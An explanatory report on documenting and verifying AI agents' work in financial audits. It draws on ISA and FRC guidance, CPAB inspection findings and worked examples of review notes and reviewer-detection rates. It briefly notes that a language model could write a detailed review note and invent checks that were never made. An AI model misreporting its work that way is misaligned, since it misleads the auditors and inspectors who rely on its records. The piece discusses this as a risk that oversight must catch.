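The engagement partner and, for a listed company, the engagement quality reviewer are the last people to examine an audit before the firm issues its opinion. They rely on the team's working papers and do not repeat the tests. A regulator's inspector who opens the file a year later also relies on those papers. When an AI agent has done part of the work, all three need the file to show what the agent did and how people checked it.

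### The last duties before the opinion

ISA 220 requires the partner to review the records of significant judgements. On the wholesaler's audit most of these are obvious, such as whether the company has set aside enough for bad debts. An agent can make others that nobody thinks of as judgements, such as accepting unsigned delivery notes from one depot. The partner therefore needs to know where the agent had a choice and what it chose, as well as which issues the manager found difficult.

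The quality reviewer discusses the significant judgements with the partner, reads selected working papers and evaluates the team's reasons. With AI-assisted work, the reviewer also needs to know whether a person or an agent reached each conclusion. If a manager decided that the bad-debt figure was reasonable and an agent only wrote up the reasons, the reviewer can question the manager about them. If the agent proposed the conclusion and the manager accepted it, the reviewer should ask what the manager checked and whether they considered a different answer. Relying on the same agent's summary of the file would be risky, because a fact the agent left out of the working papers would probably be missing from the summary too.

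The partner must then decide whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. AI can make separate tests look more independent than they are. Suppose a test of revenue and a test of receivables each have a 10% chance of missing a material error. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. But if both use delivery dates that one agent extracted, a single extraction mistake could make both tests miss the error, and the chance of that could be as high as 10%. The file would still contain two completed tests, so somebody has to trace them back to their common source.

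The last step is the partner's signature. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to accountants, argues in an article that the partner who signs must be able to follow every conclusion from input to output. No partner can personally do that for 40,000 sales, but a partner can make sure that someone on the team has followed a sample from the source documents to the conclusion, look at the results, and find out which sales nobody examined.

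### What the file must contain

The international standard on audit documentation, ISA 230, and its American counterpart, the PCAOB's AS 1215, set much the same test. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

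CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, applies this test to AI. An experienced auditor must be able to understand the AI procedures, the basis for the conclusions, and the significant judgements people made when evaluating the output. A generic note that the team used an AI tool is not enough. The requirement to identify who did the work is harder to apply, because the file may correctly name the junior who started the agent without showing who decided which documents the agent should accept.

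The FRC gives more detail in the documentation guidance that it issued in June 2025 with its example of the retailer's journals. The guidance divides the records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit:

| Subject | Firm's central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | What it does, the technology behind it, and how the firm developed and tested it | A brief description, its purpose, its version and any changes the team made |
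| Suitability | The conditions for using it | How the team met those conditions, and how it checked that the data were complete and accurate |
| Approval | The main steps in certification | Evidence of approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
| Instructions and output | Training and guidance, including ways to reduce automation bias | The data or prompts that the team entered, and how it used the output to reach a conclusion |

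The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more the FRC expects it to record centrally. This avoids hundreds of copies of the same description, but an outsider who has only the audit file may need the central records to understand that file.

The guidance is less demanding about tools that do not perform audit procedures, such as one that writes the first draft of a working paper. The team may not have to record such a tool on the audit file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion, and the significant matters, without knowing about it. The FRC reasons that excessive documentation takes time from more useful work. But an inspector may then not know whether a person or a language model drafted a paper, and the false references in Deloitte Australia's report suggest that a reviewer should look for different mistakes in each case.

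Teams that run a tool more than once may also choose whether to document the key aspects of every run or only of the last one. A team that reran an agent after entering the wrong dates does no harm by recording only the corrected run. But suppose the agent referred 30 sales to a person in its first run, 12 in its second and none in its third, with the same data and instructions each time. A file that covered only the third run would not show that the agent's results were unstable. Nor does the guidance specifically call for teams to record how many outputs people rejected or corrected.

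### Two notes on the same test

Suppose an agent matches the wholesaler's 3,400 December sales, worth £8.5 million, to delivery notes. The manager could record the review like this:

> AI output reviewed, no issues.

An experienced auditor could not work out from this note whether the manager read one delivery note or a thousand, whether the agent covered all the sales, or what would have counted as an issue. A more useful note might read:

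> The agent (version 4.2) matched 3,400 December sales to delivery notes. I agreed their total to the ledger. The agent passed 3,370 and referred 30 to me, which I resolved in the next paper. I compared 60 of the passed sales, chosen at random, with the original documents. Three came from the Leeds depot, and two of those had unsigned notes, so I checked all 110 passed sales from Leeds. I found 24 unsigned notes in total, covering sales of £60,000. All 24 customers have since confirmed delivery to us directly. I relied on the agent for the other depots because I found no errors in the 57 sales I sampled from them and because customers had confirmed most of the year-end debt.

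An inspector can repeat these checks and disagree with the conclusion. If the agent had wrongly passed 5.1% of the sales from the other depots, there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding no errors in the 57 checked. That rate would mean about 167 unsupported sales worth some £417,000, above the team's £375,000 threshold. The inspector might reasonably ask whether the customers' confirmations cover enough of those sales.

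The longer note therefore exposes the manager to a criticism that the short note would not. A team that mostly wants to avoid awkward questions may prefer to write less, even though the short note fails the documentation test outright. A language model could also write the longer note in seconds and invent the checks, so its detail doesn't prove that the review was careful. The inspector would also want to see the list of 60 sales and the customers' replies.

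### What inspectors have found

The most specific inspection evidence comes from Canada. In its interim results for 2025, CPAB (2025) reported more use of sophisticated tools that search large sets of transactions for outliers. Some audit teams used such a tool as their main source of evidence and then tested only the transactions it flagged. In one audit, the team performed no further procedures on about 98% of the company's revenue.

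This is a real version of the earlier example in which a tool labelled most of a manufacturer's sales as low risk and nobody tested them. CPAB called the tools "technology-assisted" and said they typically use set criteria or algorithms. They were therefore not necessarily AI, but the mistake would be the same with an AI tool.

CPAB also found that teams relied too heavily on cash receipts as evidence of revenue. Suppose a customer pays the manufacturer £200,000 in November for a machine due in February. A tool that matches sales to payments would pass the sale, and a person who checked the match would find it correct. But the payment does not show that the manufacturer had earned the revenue by the year-end.

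In December 2025 CPAB published *The evolving use of technology in the audit*, which covers AI-related issues from its inspections, according to Ellis (2026) in *CPAB Annual Report*. KNAV gives the most detailed account of CPAB's criticisms in a February 2026 article about a recent CPAB publication that appears to be this one. The article lists overreliance on automated tools, limited testing of transactions that an algorithm rates as low-risk, too little transparency about how tools classify risk, and a lack of meaningful challenge to the tools' conclusions. KNAV says CPAB wants firms to strengthen supervision, documentation, explainability and human oversight as tools become more autonomous. KNAV wants firms to define responsibilities for each stage of the audit but does not specify what they should be.

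CPAB found significant deficiencies in 27 of the 120 files it inspected in 2025, or 23%, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). At the four largest firms, the figure was 10 of 62, up from 8 of 65 in 2024. Technology was one of the themes in these findings, but CPAB's list of themes does not separate AI from other technology. CPAB deliberately chooses riskier audits, so its rates do not describe audits in general.

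The Canadian cases show that inspectors can detect some failures of human control from the file. If nobody tested 98% of revenue, the working papers will contain no tests of it. A manager who opened every document and clicked "approve" without reading anything is much harder to detect.

### What a sign-off proves

Audit software typically records a reviewer's approval with a name and a time. This shows little more than that someone clicked, since the approval looks the same whether the review was good or bad. The record does make some accountability possible after the fact, because it identifies a person whom the firm or a regulator can question, and a reviewer who knowingly approves unread work has created a false record.

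Thomson Reuters makes a related complaint about firms. It says that most have not worked out where in a process they need human judgement, how the software should prompt for it, and who is accountable if it does not happen. A firm that has not decided these things cannot easily collect evidence of them. Five kinds of evidence could supplement the sign-off:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | How people could game it |
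|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | That a review was too short to be real | Whether a long review involved any reading | Leave the document open |
| Logs of prompts and edits | What people asked for and changed | Whether anyone checked the text they left unchanged | Make trivial edits |
| Rejection rate | That people sometimes refuse output | Whether a low rate means a good tool or a passive reviewer | Reject output over minor points |
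| Re-performance (another person repeats part of the work) | How many errors remain after review | Whether the tool or the reviewer deserves the credit | Choose easy items to repeat |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Whether genuine errors are as easy to find | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers |

Time stamps are easy to record and are most useful for catching bad reviews. A manager who approves forty pages in 90 seconds has not read them, but an approval that takes an hour doesn't prove that the manager spent the hour reading. Logs are more informative, because an inspector can see that a manager asked the agent why it accepted an unsigned note and then changed the conclusion. But a manager who thoroughly checks a correct paper has nothing to change, so the log of edits looks the same as if they had never checked it.

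Shareholders care about whether errors remain in the audit, and re-performance is the best single measure of that. But "human-led" is also a claim about what people contributed, which re-performance doesn't measure. If another auditor repeats 60 matches and finds no mistakes, the tool may have made none for the reviewers to catch.

### Why a low rejection rate is ambiguous

The rejection rate is tempting because the software can count it automatically. Ignoring the occasions when a reviewer wrongly rejects good work, it equals the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Very different combinations can therefore give the same figure, as in this example of 2,000 outputs:

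| | Good tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 25 | 200 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 80% | 10% |
| Outputs rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rejection rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left in the file | 5 | 180 |

A firm that reports a 1% rejection rate could be in either position and might not know which. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because the tool may be improving or the reviewers may be losing interest.

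A firm can tell the careful reviewer from the passive one by planting known errors in the output. If it plants 50, the careful reviewer should catch about 40 and the passive one about 5. A reviewer who catches 30 has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but with only 50 errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

The detection rate also makes the rejection rate more useful. Suppose this reviewer rejected 20 genuine errors among 2,000 outputs. If they catch 60% of genuine errors, there were probably about 33, and about 13 remain. Across the plausible range of detection rates, between 8 and 23 remain. The firm could then decide whether that many errors matter enough in this test for someone to do more work.

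This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. An average of 60% could hide a serious weakness. For example, the reviewer might have found all 25 planted wrong amounts but only 5 of 25 planted omissions. If the tool's errors are mostly omissions, the relevant detection rate is 20%. The firm should also count how often the reviewer rejects correct output, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

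### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

A realistic test of a reviewer takes a long time. At two minutes per output, a test with 50 errors among 500 outputs takes about 17 hours. But one output in ten is wrong, and a reviewer who keeps finding errors will probably stay more alert than one who seldom does. At an error rate of 1%, a test with 50 errors would need 5,000 outputs and about 167 hours, which is impractical for each reviewer. The firm could instead split the 5,000 outputs among 50 reviewers, at a little over three hours each. This would give a reasonable estimate for the firm as a whole but very little information about any one reviewer.

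Planting errors in a live audit file would also be dangerous, because an error that nobody caught could end up supporting the opinion. The firm can use a copy of a finished audit instead, but reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they would in February with a deadline the next day. The result is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what they catch in ordinary work.

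Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish prompts and edits, which can contain a client's contracts or an auditor's suspicions about the client's managers. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals, since a firm could publish the share of planted errors its reviewers caught across all training exercises without revealing anything about a client. Inspectors can already read confidential working papers, so they could examine the detailed results.

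The hardest objection to answer is that firms can game these measures. If a firm rewards managers for a high rejection rate, they will reject more work, often for trivial reasons such as punctuation. A firm that publishes its detection rate has a reason to plant easy errors. To prevent that, the regulator could choose the errors itself or take them from mistakes that inspectors have found in real audits. This would cost the regulator money and require expertise in the tools. Ellis reports that CPAB plans to use more specialists to evaluate technology used in audits, which would add to that expertise.

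None of these objections is a reason not to measure. A firm that already keeps logs could check a small sample of short reviews every month and run one exercise a year with planted errors. Neither would prove that a particular audit was human-led, but the firm would have more evidence than its sign-offs alone.

### What audit committees and investors can see

The directors on a company's audit committee, who oversee its accounts and deal with its auditor, can ask about the AI used in their own audit, and many have begun to. CPAB's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), which draws on four forums held in the first half of the year, reports that committees want to know how auditors use AI and how firms build challenge and validation into the process. Committee members also worried that people might expect more from an AI-enabled audit than auditors are responsible for.

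In its interim results, CPAB suggested questions for audit committees to ask, including how much AI the auditor used, how it tested the accuracy of the data, how the tool reaches its conclusions, how the firm established that the tool was fit for purpose, and how the team showed professional scepticism. An auditor could answer the last question with a vague reassurance, so a committee would learn more by asking how many items the agent passed without human review, how many of those people later checked, and how many turned out to be wrong.

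Canadian audit committees also receive the findings if CPAB inspects their own company's audit, and since March 2025 firms have had to share significant findings. Most committees will not receive any in a given year. CPAB inspected 120 files in 2025, while the firms it oversees audit about 8,500 companies and funds. CPAB itself was refused access to the papers of an auditor in China who had worked on part of one group audit.

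Investors see less, but they can read the audit opinion, the reports that large firms publish about their own quality management, and the results of inspections. CPAB began publishing a report on each inspected firm in March 2026, as the PCAOB has done for several years, but the Canadian reports do not name the companies whose audits CPAB inspected. An investor can use these reports to compare firms but can't find out who checked an agent's work on a particular company's audit.

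Firms can also use inspection results to make claims that outsiders can't test. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the share of EY's inspected US audits with the most serious kind of deficiency fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY called this the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. AI may have contributed to this large improvement, but EY also spent the money on training and reorganising work, and the PCAOB does not inspect the same set of audits every year. Outsiders can't tell from the published rates how much each of these factors contributed.

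International results, by contrast, have worsened since 2022. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with findings fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose every year to 35% in 2025. Without further evidence, AI should be neither blamed for this rise nor credited with EY's improvement. To learn how AI affects inspection results, regulators would have to record which tools each inspected audit used, what people reviewed, and whether the deficiency arose in that part of the work.

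### Can inspectors enforce guidance?

Most of the new official material on AI in audits is not binding. The FRC states that it assesses firms only against the auditing and quality management standards, not against its documentation guidance. *AI And Technology In Audit* (Grant Thornton Malta, 2026) explains that the IAASB's first guide, published in November 2026, adds no requirements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the AICPA, a professional body in the United States, has issued a practice aid on how companies and their auditors use AI. Critics can therefore argue that inspectors have nothing to enforce.

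As a general claim, this is wrong. CPAB did not need a rule about AI to find fault with an audit that left 98% of revenue untested, because the existing standards require sufficient evidence whatever tool the auditor uses. The short file note would also fail the ordinary documentation test. In July 2026, India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), said that relying excessively on a machine's output may itself be a failure of professional competence, judgement and due care, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*. Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* reports that the NFRA also says auditors must be able to explain any use of technology that is material to their approach.

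The argument is stronger for less extreme cases. Suppose an inspector thinks the manager should have checked 125 of the wholesaler's passed sales instead of 60. The standards require sufficient evidence but give no number, and the firm can defend its choice with test results, an approved methodology and a detailed note, so two reasonable inspectors might disagree about whether 60 was enough. An inspector would also struggle to fault a firm for not measuring what its reviewers catch, or for advertising its audits as human-led, because no auditing standard appears to cover either.

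More binding rules are possible. The PCAOB recently asked stakeholders whether it should explore setting standards on AI, according to Mint's *AI fears have faded, but auditors must retain human edge*. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not cover how a firm evaluates whether a tool is appropriate, according to the Federal Register notice. The IAASB's proposals of August 2026 would revise the definition of audit evidence and put more emphasis on the intended purpose of each procedure, Grant Thornton Malta reports. That emphasis could help an inspector challenge a team that treated a tool's ranking of sales as a test of those sales.

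A requirement to keep records would be easier to apply across different tools than a fixed minimum amount of review, which would be a poor rule for the same reasons it was a poor definition of "human-led". It could require teams to state which conclusions an AI system first drafted, which outputs a person compared with the sources, how many errors that person found, and what nobody checked. An inspector could then quickly tell whether the team had complied, and would have better evidence for the harder decision about whether it had done enough.
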